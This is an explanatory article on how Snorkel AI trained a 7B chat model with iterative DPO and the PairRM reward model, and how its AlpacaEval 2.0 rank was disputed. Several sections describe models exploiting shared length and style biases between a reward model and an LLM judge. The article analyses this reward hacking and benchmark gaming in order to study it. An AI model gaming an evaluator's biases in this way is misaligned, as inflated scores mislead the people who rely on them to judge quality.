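# Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO: its training, its AlpacaEval rank and the dispute over what the rank showed

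## How the model was trained and scored

Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO is a chat model, a language model trained to answer instructions. Hoang Tran, Chris Glaze and Braden Hancock built it at Snorkel AI, a company that sells software for labelling data and fine-tuning models, and the company released it in January 2024. It has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which made it small even then. Anyone can download the weights, and the Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. The model became known for ranking above far larger commercial systems on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which one language model grades the answers of others. People soon disputed what that rank showed, partly because the training had also made the model's answers much longer.

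Three parts of the model's name describe how it was trained. "Mistral" refers to the base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which the French company Mistral AI had already tuned to follow instructions. PairRM is a small reward model, trained to predict which answers people or a stronger model would prefer. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, without a reinforcement learning loop.

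Snorkel AI built the model to advertise a method. The company's announcement of 24 January described how its customers first build a reward model for their own field and then use it to sort a language model's answers into training pairs (Snorkel AI, 2024). An off-the-shelf reward model was enough for this demonstration because AlpacaEval covers general instructions.

### The training loop

The model card, Snorkel AI's *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO*, gives the procedure in four steps:

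1. The current model generates five answers to each of 20,000 prompts.
2. PairRM ranks the five answers.
3. DPO trains the model on the top answer (chosen) and the bottom answer (rejected).
4. The resulting model becomes the starting point for the next round, for three rounds in total.

The training method was iterative DPO, in which each round's pairs come from the previous round's model. Across all rounds, training produced about 300,000 answers and 60,000 pairs. The pairs excluded the three middle-ranked answers to each prompt.

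The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 instructions with answers from many language models. Snorkel AI used only the prompts from a cleaned version, which has 61,100 training examples according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Wu, Sun and colleagues copied Snorkel's set-up to test a rival training method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). To avoid overfitting, they split the prompts into three portions and used a different one in each round, and they report that Snorkel did the same.

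Snorkel paired the answer PairRM ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. In the cleaned UltraFeedback data, the chosen answer is also the one with the highest score, but the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. Any trait, good or bad, that consistently raises an answer's PairRM ranking should therefore differ more between the two answers in Snorkel's pairs, which gives DPO a clearer signal to increase it.

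Tran gives the reasons for the design in Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024). In the team's earlier experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, the training loss sometimes diverged and the model became very repetitive. DPO was more stable and cost less to run. Generating new answers each round also let the model learn behaviour that nobody had specified. Tran gives the example of a model that doesn't habitually say "thank you" but might produce the phrase by chance. If the reward model scores it highly, training makes it more common.

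The original form of DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), also begins with answers sampled from the model, although they expected most users to reuse existing preference datasets. Tran is therefore not quite right to contrast Snorkel's method with the original by saying that the original relied on human-written text. Snorkel added the repetition and the automatic ranking, though it was not alone in this. Snorkel AI credits *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which researchers at Meta and New York University posted on 18 January 2024, with a similar loop in which the language model ranks its own answers. Snorkel preferred an external reward model because, in its experience, most business uses need one that subject experts have guided.

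### How PairRM turns comparisons into a ranking

PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the model it helped to train. Most reward models take a prompt and one answer and output a score. PairRM takes a prompt and two answers together and outputs a measure of how much better one is than the other. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued for this design in *LLM-BLENDER*, saying that answers from good models often differ only slightly and that even people find it hard to grade such answers without comparing them directly.

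Write $s(y, y'; x)$ for PairRM's output when it compares answer $y$ with answer $y'$ to prompt $x$. A positive value favours $y$. As Wu and colleagues explain, the output converts into a probability that $y$ is the better answer:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y,y';x)}}{1+e^{s(y,y';x)}}$$

To rank several answers, each one needs a single number. Wu and colleagues average an answer's comparisons with all $K$ answers in the group, itself included:

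$$\text{score}(y_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y_i, y_k; x)$$

As an invented example, suppose that comparing three answers gives $s(A,B)=1.2$, $s(A,C)=2.0$ and $s(B,C)=0.5$, that reversing a comparison flips the sign, and that comparing an answer with itself gives 0.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.07 |
| B | −1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.23 |
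| C | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.83 |

A becomes the chosen answer and C the rejected one. B plays no further part, though it helped to set the other two scores.

In the example, A beats B by 1.2 and B beats C by 0.5, but A beats C by 2.0 rather than 1.7, the sum of the first two margins. PairRM can produce this pattern, which would be impossible for a reward model that gave each answer its own fixed score. It can even produce circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though averaging the comparisons still yields a ranking.

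In practice, the result of a comparison can also change when the two answers swap places in the input. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to reduce this effect. Their default ranking method compares every pair in both orders, which takes 20 comparisons for five answers, and combines the results. If the two results for each pair are exact opposites, this gives the same ranking as the average above. Snorkel AI says that PairRM did the ranking but does not specify which formula it used.

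LLM-Blender, the research project behind PairRM, tested it against human judgments of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. PairRM agreed with people 59% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 34% for random choice. That is impressive for its size, but it means many individual labels are wrong. Random errors largely cancel out over 20,000 pairs, but a consistent bias does not and can build up over three rounds of training. PairRM also processes only the first 412 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer, roughly 300 English words, so it cannot judge the later part of a long one.

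### What DPO does with each pair

DPO compares two models: the one in training, and a frozen copy called the reference model. For any answer $y$, the log-ratio

$$h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is positive if the answer is more probable under the model in training than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

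$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

Here

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "winner" and "loser");
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$;
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer;
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference;
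- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The loss for a whole dataset is the average over its pairs.

The formula comes from RLHF. There, training looks for the model that earns the highest reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem, in which the best model satisfies

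$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take far too much computation, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one answer is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

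At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If training then moves the log-ratios to +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the chosen answer becomes about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.474. The factor that scales this pair's effect on the parameters also drops, from 0.50 to 0.38, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

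The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.474, although the chosen answer would then be less probable than before training. Wu and colleagues see this as a weakness of DPO, and their own method sets a separate target for each answer. DPO also does not use the size of the gap between PairRM's scores. In the example above, it uses only the fact that A won and C lost, not their scores of 1.07 and −0.83.

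Snorkel AI's description omits the value of $\beta$ and the temperature, which controls how varied the five answers are. More important, it does not identify the reference model in the second and third rounds. If each round used the previous round's model as its reference, the penalty covered only the latest step, and the model could drift further from Mistral's original with every round. If the original remained the reference, the penalty limited the total drift across all three rounds. The instruction to use each new model as the base for the next round suggests the first arrangement, which Wu and colleagues also adopted for their method, but does not confirm it.

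For other training details, Snorkel points to the recipe for Zephyr, an earlier chat model, in Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook, a set of public training scripts. This is consistent with the saved training arguments in Snorkel AI's *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO* repository, which refer to the handbook's DPO configuration. Snorkel also published the pairs for each round. Anyone repeating the training therefore has the data and the general recipe but must work out the reference model themselves.

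### Where PairRM's preferences came from

Snorkel AI states that the training used only UltraFeedback's prompts, with "no external LLM responses used". This is true of the answers, since the base model or one of its successors wrote all of them. But the preferences between answers came from PairRM, which had learned them from its own training data.

LLM-Blender lists six datasets used to train PairRM, including human comparisons of summaries, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, and UltraFeedback. It describes all six as human-preference datasets, which is wrong for UltraFeedback. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) classes UltraFeedback as AI feedback because GPT-4 rated its 255,864 answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. PairRM was therefore trained partly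 on GPT-4's judgments.

The 2023 paper by Jiang and colleagues describes an earlier ranker, which was trained on different data from PairRM. The earlier ranker learned from automatic measures of how closely each answer resembled a reference answer, and ChatGPT judged pairs only for the test set. PairRM was released on 10 November 2023, according to the release notes of Jiang, Ren and Lin's *LLM-Blender* package (2024).

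Snorkel's statement is thus accurate as worded, but it is easy to read too much into it. No stronger model wrote answers for the training, but a stronger model's preferences helped decide which answers won. Wu and colleagues claim more broadly that their own PairRM-trained models had no external supervision from GPT-4 in either answers or preferences, which is true only if supervision through the reward model does not count.

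The judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo, is closely related to GPT-4, which rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Through this link, Snorkel's model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. PairRM had also probably trained on GPT-4's ratings of other answers to many of the same instructions that Snorkel used.

The size of the effect is hard to tell because LLM-Blender does not give each dataset's share of the training. GPT-4's preferences also partly reflect human ones. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on its dataset predicted human preferences better than open-source rivals, by more than 6.3 percent on average. PairRM, in turn, does not simply reproduce GPT-4's judgments. For *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), researchers relabelled UltraFeedback's pairs with PairRM before comparing them with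 other PairRM-labelled pairs, so that the experiment would not mix two annotators.

### The raw win rate and best-of-16

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure. The tested model answers each instruction once, and GPT-4 Turbo supplies a comparison answer. A second use of GPT-4 Turbo, as the LLM judge, takes in both answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100:

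$$\text{raw win rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's probability for instruction $i$. If there were only four instructions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the raw win rate would be 40, even though the judge favoured the tested model on just one of the four.

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50 against itself by definition, so a model that scores below 50 loses to it on average, whatever its leaderboard rank. The judge receives the two answers in random order, which guards against a bias toward whichever comes first. The raw win rate does not correct for the length or style of the answers.

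Snorkel AI entered its model in two forms. The model by itself, giving one answer per instruction, scored 30.22. The second form used best-of-16, in which the model generated 16 answers to each instruction, PairRM ranked them, and only the top one went to the judge. It scored 34.86.

Best-of-16 filters the model's answers at test time without changing its weights. It requires generating 16 times as much text, or 12,880 answers for the full benchmark. The higher score therefore comes from the model and PairRM together, and someone who downloads the model alone gets the version that scored 30.22. The filter also applies PairRM's preferences again, after three rounds of training on them. LLM-Blender recommends the same step for other language models, so part of the higher score reflects a technique that any competitor on the leaderboard could have used.

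## What the leaderboard rank was taken to show

### The ranks at release

On the model card, Snorkel AI ranked the model third by itself (30.22) and second with best-of-16 (34.86), behind GPT-4 Turbo. Snorkel AI's fuller version of the card lists the base model's score as 14.72. Three rounds of training therefore slightly more than doubled the raw win rate, and picking the best of 16 answers added 4.64 points.

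Snorkel AI also called 30.22 the highest score at the time for an open-source base model, meaning a system built on openly available weights. If both ranks describe the same leaderboard, only GPT-4 Turbo and Snorkel's own best-of-16 entry ranked above the model, so it had also outscored every other commercial system there, including the original GPT-4 at 23.6.

Snorkel AI was less precise in its announcement of 24 January than in the model card. It credited second place to "only an open-source 7B parameter model" and invited readers to download that model, but did not mention best-of-16, without which the model ranked third.

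In April 2024, Tran wrote for Snorkel AI that the company had placed a model "at the top" of the leaderboard, and further down that it had come second to GPT-4. The two statements fit together if GPT-4 Turbo counts as the yardstick and not as a competitor, which is fair enough for a model that scores 50 by definition. (Tran wrote "GPT-4", but the original GPT-4 was a separate entry, well below Snorkel's.)

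Tran's other claim, a lead of more than seven points over the next-best competitor, is harder to square with the scores. Dubois and colleagues printed part of the leaderboard as it stood on 19 March 2024, with each system's raw win rate and the number of places it moved when they corrected for length. Working back from those moves gives the order by raw win rate:

| Raw rank | System | Raw win rate |
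|---|---|---:|
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 |
| 2 | Snorkel's model with best-of-16 | 34.9 |
| 3 | Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 33.2 |
| 4 | pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 31.2 |
| 5 and 6 | Not printed | 29.0 to 31.2 |
| 7 | Claude 3 Opus | 29.0 |
| 8 | Samba-CoE-v0.2-best-of-16 | 27.0 |

Snorkel's model by itself, at 30.22, fills one of the two gaps. The other is very probably Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI. 01.AI says in *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs* that Yi-34B-Chat came second to GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of GPT-4, on data up to January 2024. GPT-4 was eleventh on the March board, and other systems held every place above it except the two gaps. If 01.AI meant AlpacaEval 2.0, Yi-34B-Chat scored at least 29.0, and Snorkel's third place puts Yi-34B-Chat below 30.22. Snorkel's January lead would then be between 4.6 and 5.9 points. Tran doesn't name the competitor,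 so the seven points remain unexplained.

The model did keep its rank for more than a month, as claimed. Its best-of-16 entry was still second on 19 March, almost eight weeks after the announcement. By then, however, two other systems with PairRM in their names had passed the model's single-answer score.

### Ranking answers instead of writing them

Snorkel AI took the result as evidence for an approach it calls programmatic alignment. It argues that a company that wants a chat model for its own business usually finds off-the-shelf models inadequate and has to train one further, which requires data about what good answers look like. As Tran explains for Snorkel AI, feedback from real users is hard to find, and indirect signals, such as whether someone clicked a link, can mislead. OpenAI hired many people to rank answers, but most companies can't afford to.

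Snorkel AI proposes automating the ranking. It argues that building a model to rank, score or classify answers is simpler than assembling a high-quality, hand-annotated set of long answers. A compliance officer can quickly see that a reply contains investment advice, but would need weeks to write a thousand good replies. Once the reward model exists, it can rank as many answers as the language model can generate. DPO then trains the language model on those rankings, so a small specialised model can steer a much larger general one.

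This is also Snorkel's commercial argument. Customers would use the company's platform, Snorkel Flow, to label data in bulk with rules or other code, and those labels would train a reward model specific to each customer. Tran's example is a bank or insurer whose chat model must never give anything resembling personal financial advice. The firm's own experts would help build a reward model that enforces this rule. Tran expected that Snorkel would probably not use PairRM for customers at all, because "good" means something different in each business.

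For the same reason, the company did not let the language model judge its own responses, whereas contemporary work on self-rewarding models did. Snorkel AI accepted that self-judging may work for general-purpose models, but argued against it for business uses based on experience rather than a comparison. One reply is that a capable language model could apply the bank's rules if they were included in its prompt.

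The AlpacaEval result tested only the last step of this argument. The demonstration used PairRM, an existing reward model whose expensive labelling had been done earlier and elsewhere, so it could not show that building a reward model is cheap. The announcement listed public demonstrations of the full method, with business-specific data, as ongoing work.

The result shows that a small reward model can substantially shift a much larger language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether the answers improved depends on the benchmark. Snorkel AI considered AlpacaEval 2.0 suitable and representative when the goal is to match general human preferences, but acknowledged that it does not capture everything a language model can do.

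### The case that the reward model and the judge shared biases

One can accept all of this and still doubt the rank. If the method moves a model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, a high score from a judge that scores responses similarly is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. This argument has three premises, and each has some support.

**The judge favours features that do not always make an answer better.** In *AlpacaEval*, the benchmark's documentation, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that when two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, a GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time, and one version of a GPT-4 Turbo judge did so 65% of the time. The GPT-4 judge also chose an answer with a list over one without 69% of the time. From reading examples, the team concluded that automatic judges give more weight to style than to content such as factual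 accuracy. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* carried a caution about longer outputs.

Tran confirmed in April that PairRM also favoured longer answers. It could have learned this preference from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, the human votes in its training data, or both.

An experiment on a related effect makes the GPT-4 route more plausible. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then used the three large models as judges. When the GPT-4o and Gemini copies competed on AlpacaEval 2.0, each copy's win rate under its own teacher was on average 18.4% above its mean for the two judges, as would happen if each copy won 59.2% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40.8% under the other. Between the GPT-4o and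 Llama copies, the figure was only 1.4%. In further tests, the bias was greatest for the smallest trained models, perhaps because they mainly learn surface features such as format.

That experiment gives no estimate of the effect on Snorkel's score, because its teachers wrote the answers, while PairRM only ranked answers that Snorkel's model had written.

**Training reinforces those preferences along with quality.** The data used for DPO records which answer won but not why. As a simplified example, suppose that PairRM scores an answer $q + b$, where $q$ is quality and $b$ is a bonus for length, and that the two vary independently with the same distribution. Choosing the answer with the highest total then raises both by the same amount on average, say 1 each. The measured improvement would be 1 with a judge that scores only quality and 2 with a judge that has the same length bonus.

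The score therefore rises faster than quality. Quality may still rise, as it does in the example, but the argument alone is not enough to determine by how much.

The weak point is the assumption that a preference for length is only a bias, since people also tend to prefer longer answers. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, human annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the human majority in 62.2% of cases, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, trace part of the effect to longer answers containing more information. Some of what PairRM and the judge share may therefore be a reasonable human preference.

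AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected for this reason. They began correcting for it after the benchmark became a public leaderboard because, according to Dubois and colleagues, AI systems could game these biases in ways that would probably not work on human biases. A mild preference for the fuller of two ordinary answers does little harm until developers start training models to exploit it.

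### Gaming with and without intent

When Dubois and colleagues corrected the scores for length, proprietary models mostly rose in rank, and the biggest drops were among open-source models trained with RLHF. They considered this consistent with the hypothesis that "existing open models had exploited the length bias". Snorkel's best-of-16 entry fell eight places, as did the two other systems with PairRM in their names.

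The pattern is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the same losses would appear if open-source developers simply preferred thorough answers. Change in rank is also a crude measure, since guanaco-13b, near the bottom of the board, fell 12 places on a change of half a point.

The word "exploited" also covers two kinds of conduct. A developer might know that the judge favours length and choose training data or a reward model that will produce longer answers. Or a developer might choose a reward model for general quality, and optimisation might then make answers longer because longer ones rank higher. This can happen without anyone intending or even noticing it.

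Snorkel AI's actions fit the second description better. The company stated on the model card that GPT-4 Turbo is biased toward longer responses, that PairRM might be too, and that the resulting longer answers "can be among the factors to our higher ranks". This was not a concession to later criticism, because the passage already appears in an early copy of the card from Snorkel AI, which lacks the later version's acknowledgement of a paper dated 28 January. The company also asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust scores for length, which lowered its own model's score by several points.

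Still, when the team chose PairRM, AlpacaEval's bias was publicly known and LLM-Blender was advertising PairRM's results on the benchmark. Choosing a reward model with a good record on a benchmark is ordinary practice, but it selects for performance on that benchmark. The caveat about length appeared only on the model card, and the announcement gave just the rank.

Intent matters for judging the company and choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change what the score of 30.22 shows about the answers. Disclosure rules might deter deliberate gaming, but a developer acting in good faith would still game the metric unintentionally unless the metric or the reward model changed.

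### Length and transfer

If answers of equal length are compared, most of the 15.5-point gain over the base model should remain if training mainly improved the answers, but disappear if it mainly taught the model to write more.

Length control alone cannot settle what the rank showed, because PairRM and the judge may both give higher scores to other features of style, such as lists or a certain tone. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) reproduces the leaderboard of 22 May 2024, on which a model called Storm-7B scores 52.5, above GPT-4 Turbo's own 50. Correcting for length lowers its score only to 48.9. Either a very small model had nearly matched GPT-4 Turbo on these instructions, or something besides length was raising its score. Checking whether style raised the score of Snorkel's model requires other tests, such as the harder prompts of Arena-Hard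 and questions with fixed correct answers, where a style that the judge scores highly helps less or not at all.

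## How much of the score came from longer answers

One extra sentence in the prompt can move an AlpacaEval score by more than ten points. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo in one run to answer with as much detail as possible, and in another to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information. The detailed answers had a raw win rate of 64.3% and the concise ones 22.9% against the model's own ordinary answers, which score 50% by definition. Asking for detail also raised the scores of weaker models. Claude 2.1 went from 15.7% to 24.4%, slightly above the original GPT-4's score with ordinary answers. A training method that only lengthened answers could therefore have raised a model's rank on the leaderboard.

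### The length-controlled win rate

The length-controlled (LC) win rate estimates what a model would have scored if its answers had been as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction $x$ from three terms:

$$P(\text{tested answer wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

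Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is GPT-4 Turbo, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss.

- The model term is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage against GPT-4 Turbo, after the other two terms have taken their share.
- In the length term, $\Delta$ is the length of the tested answer minus that of the comparison answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length goes with winning for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so each further stretch of text counts for less.
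- In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ stands for how hard instruction $x$ is for GPT-4 Turbo, and the $\psi$ values set how much that matters for each model. This term makes the estimate more precise but does not correct a bias.

The length term is zero when the two answers are equally long. Deleting it from the fitted formula therefore gives the regression's prediction for equal lengths, and the LC win rate is the average of those predictions:

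$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

In an invented example, the model term is −1, the instruction term is 0 and $\phi_m = 0.8$. An answer one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's then has a 40% chance of winning, which rises to 44% at two standard deviations. At equal length the chance is 27%, and the LC win rate uses this figure.

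The regression can separate the effect of length from that of general ability only because the length difference varies between instructions. It estimates $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models together, and fits the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

### Where the correction came from

Snorkel AI attributes most of its model's later fall to a scoring change that the company had requested. The claim is partly right. Hoang Tran, whom Dubois and colleagues thank as Viet Hoang Tran Duong, opened a GitHub issue proposing a "length-balanced" win rate. This is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the tested model wrote more than GPT-4 Turbo and one for those where it wrote less. For example, a model that won 35% of 700 comparisons with longer answers and 15% of 105 with shorter ones would have a raw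 win rate of 32.4% and a length-balanced one of 25%.

Balázs Galambosi, later an author of the LC paper, replied in the same thread with a different idea, and a commentator on X known as Teortaxes made a similar proposal. They wanted to normalise the score, dividing the raw win rate by some function of the lengths. Dubois and colleagues tested both proposals against regression:

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Points gained by truncation |
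|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The first column compares each ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models. Gameability is the relative spread of a model's scores when the prompt asks for concise, ordinary or detailed answers. The last column comes from a deliberate attack, in which the team cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than GPT-4 Turbo's and about as long. The truncated answers nearly all lose, and a naive regression attributes the losses to their shortness. Correcting for length with that regression raised the score from a raw 3.7 to 25.9. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ brought it down to 12.2. Length balancing did far worse, presumably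 because a few good answers can make up one of its two equally weighted groups.

Regression did better on the first two columns, but normalisation was more resistant to truncation. The improvement in correlation over the raw win rate is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, which misses the usual threshold for significance. But the regression score can also still be read as a win rate, since a model scores 50 against itself and swapping the two models turns 30 into 70.

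Tran thus helped start the change, but the leaderboard adopted someone else's method. Dubois and colleagues also credit people on Twitter who had called for a correction. Tran's claim about the correction's effect is better supported. The correction moved Snorkel's best-of-16 entry from second to tenth on the March leaderboard. By 9 April the entry was twelfth, so newer models probably account for only the last two places of the drop.

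### The model's score after the correction

Wu and colleagues list raw and corrected scores for Snorkel's model and its base model, along with the average length of their answers in characters:

| Model | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 14.72 | 17.11 | 1,676 |
| Base model, best-of-16 | 17.94 | 22.45 | 1,529 |
| Snorkel's model | 30.22 | 26.39 | 2,736 |
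| Snorkel's model, best-of-16 | 34.86 | 29.97 | 2,616 |

Three rounds of training lengthened the answers by 63%. The raw win rate rose by 15.5 points and the length-controlled win rate by 9.3, which suggests that length accounts for about 40% of the raw gain. The share is the same in log-odds, the scale the regression uses.

The share is still only a rough guide. The correction adds 2.4 points to the base model's score because its answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, which average 2,049 characters, and subtracts 3.8 from Snorkel's because its answers are longer. Each adjustment depends on a separate estimate of $\phi_m$. If longer answers also contained more useful material, the correction removes some of that benefit. The penalty on $\phi_m$ has the opposite effect, because it leaves some of the influence of length in the model term.

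The verbosity test gives a sense of how much wordiness can slip past the correction. Asking for detail raised the LC win rate of Claude 2.1 by 5.0 points and that of GPT-4's June 2023 version by 3.6. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the closest relative of Snorkel's base model in the test, it raised the raw win rate by 6.3 points but slightly lowered the corrected one. Snorkel's corrected gain of 9.3 is almost twice the largest of these, so it is hard to put down to wordiness alone. (Three rounds of optimisation might, of course, find a kind of wordiness that pays better than anything a prompt can elicit.)

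The length correction matters more for the model's standing against its rivals. On the raw score, the best-of-16 entry led GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers averaged just 1,140 characters, by 19 points (34.9 to 15.8), but after the correction the two were about even (30.0 to 30.2).

### What made the answers longer

Tran and both teams that reran Snorkel's recipe attribute the longer answers to PairRM's preference for length. Wu and colleagues use this bias to explain the long answers of one of their comparison models. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, call the growth in length "inevitable" because PairRM is more likely to pick longer answers as winners and the effect accumulates as the model trains on its own output. The two papers are not fully independent, since Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu worked on both.

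Length alone does not explain PairRM's rankings, however. Using the answer it ranked highest out of 16 (best-of-16) shortened the base model's average answer from 1,676 to 1,529 characters, and it shortened the answers of Snorkel's model as well. Best-of-16 also raised the base model's LC win rate by 5.3 points without any training. For models trained with Wu and colleagues' own method, it lengthened answers, but by fewer than 50 characters.

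PairRM's 412-token limit, very roughly 1,800 characters, is another problem for this account. PairRM could reward an answer for filling that space, but it could not directly reward text beyond the limit, where much of the growth in length occurred.

Answers have also grown longer without PairRM. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 ranked its own answers, and over three rounds their average length went from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 characters. The raw win rate rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. The model's rankings may also have been biased toward longer answers, so this result shows that PairRM is not the only possible cause of the growth, but it does not rule out biased ranking in general.

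DPO itself may be part of the cause. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected answers 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well beyond the typical length of either chosen or rejected answers. Smaller values of $\beta$, which allow more drift from the reference model, produced longer answers.

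To find out why, Park and colleagues looked at the reward implied by the trained model, $\beta$ times the log-ratio $h(y)$ in the DPO loss. On the training data, this reward had little or no relation to length. On answers that the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variation. A weak preference for length in the training data had apparently become a strong one on answers outside it. Snorkel's loop may limit this somewhat, since PairRM ranks fresh answers at the start of each round, but the pairs stay fixed within a round, as they did in Park and colleagues' experiments.

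*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of the reward model's role. It used one round of a very similar recipe, in which the model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the model on those pairs. One version used the reward model's original scores, while the other subtracted the estimated average reward at each answer length so that length no longer predicted reward.

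| Model and reward model | Length before DPO | After DPO, original rewards | After DPO, calibrated rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B with FsfairX | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B with GRM | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B with FsfairX | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B with GRM | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

Calibration removed all the growth in length for Llama 3 and more than half of it for Gemma 2. It also raised the final LC win rate by about 7 to 10 points in every case, so favouring longer answers seems to have limited these models' improvement. Huang and colleagues did not test PairRM, but their result suggests that the ranking causes most of the growth in length in a recipe like Snorkel's.

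That view is compatible with the best-of-16 results. DPO learns from the contrast between the top and bottom answers, while best-of-16 uses only the top one. If the answers PairRM ranks last tend to be very short, the chosen answers can be longer than the rejected ones without being longer than average. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) plots the lengths of best-of-N picks and of chosen and rejected answers in DPO data for other reward models. Anyone could do the same for PairRM with the pairs that Snorkel published.

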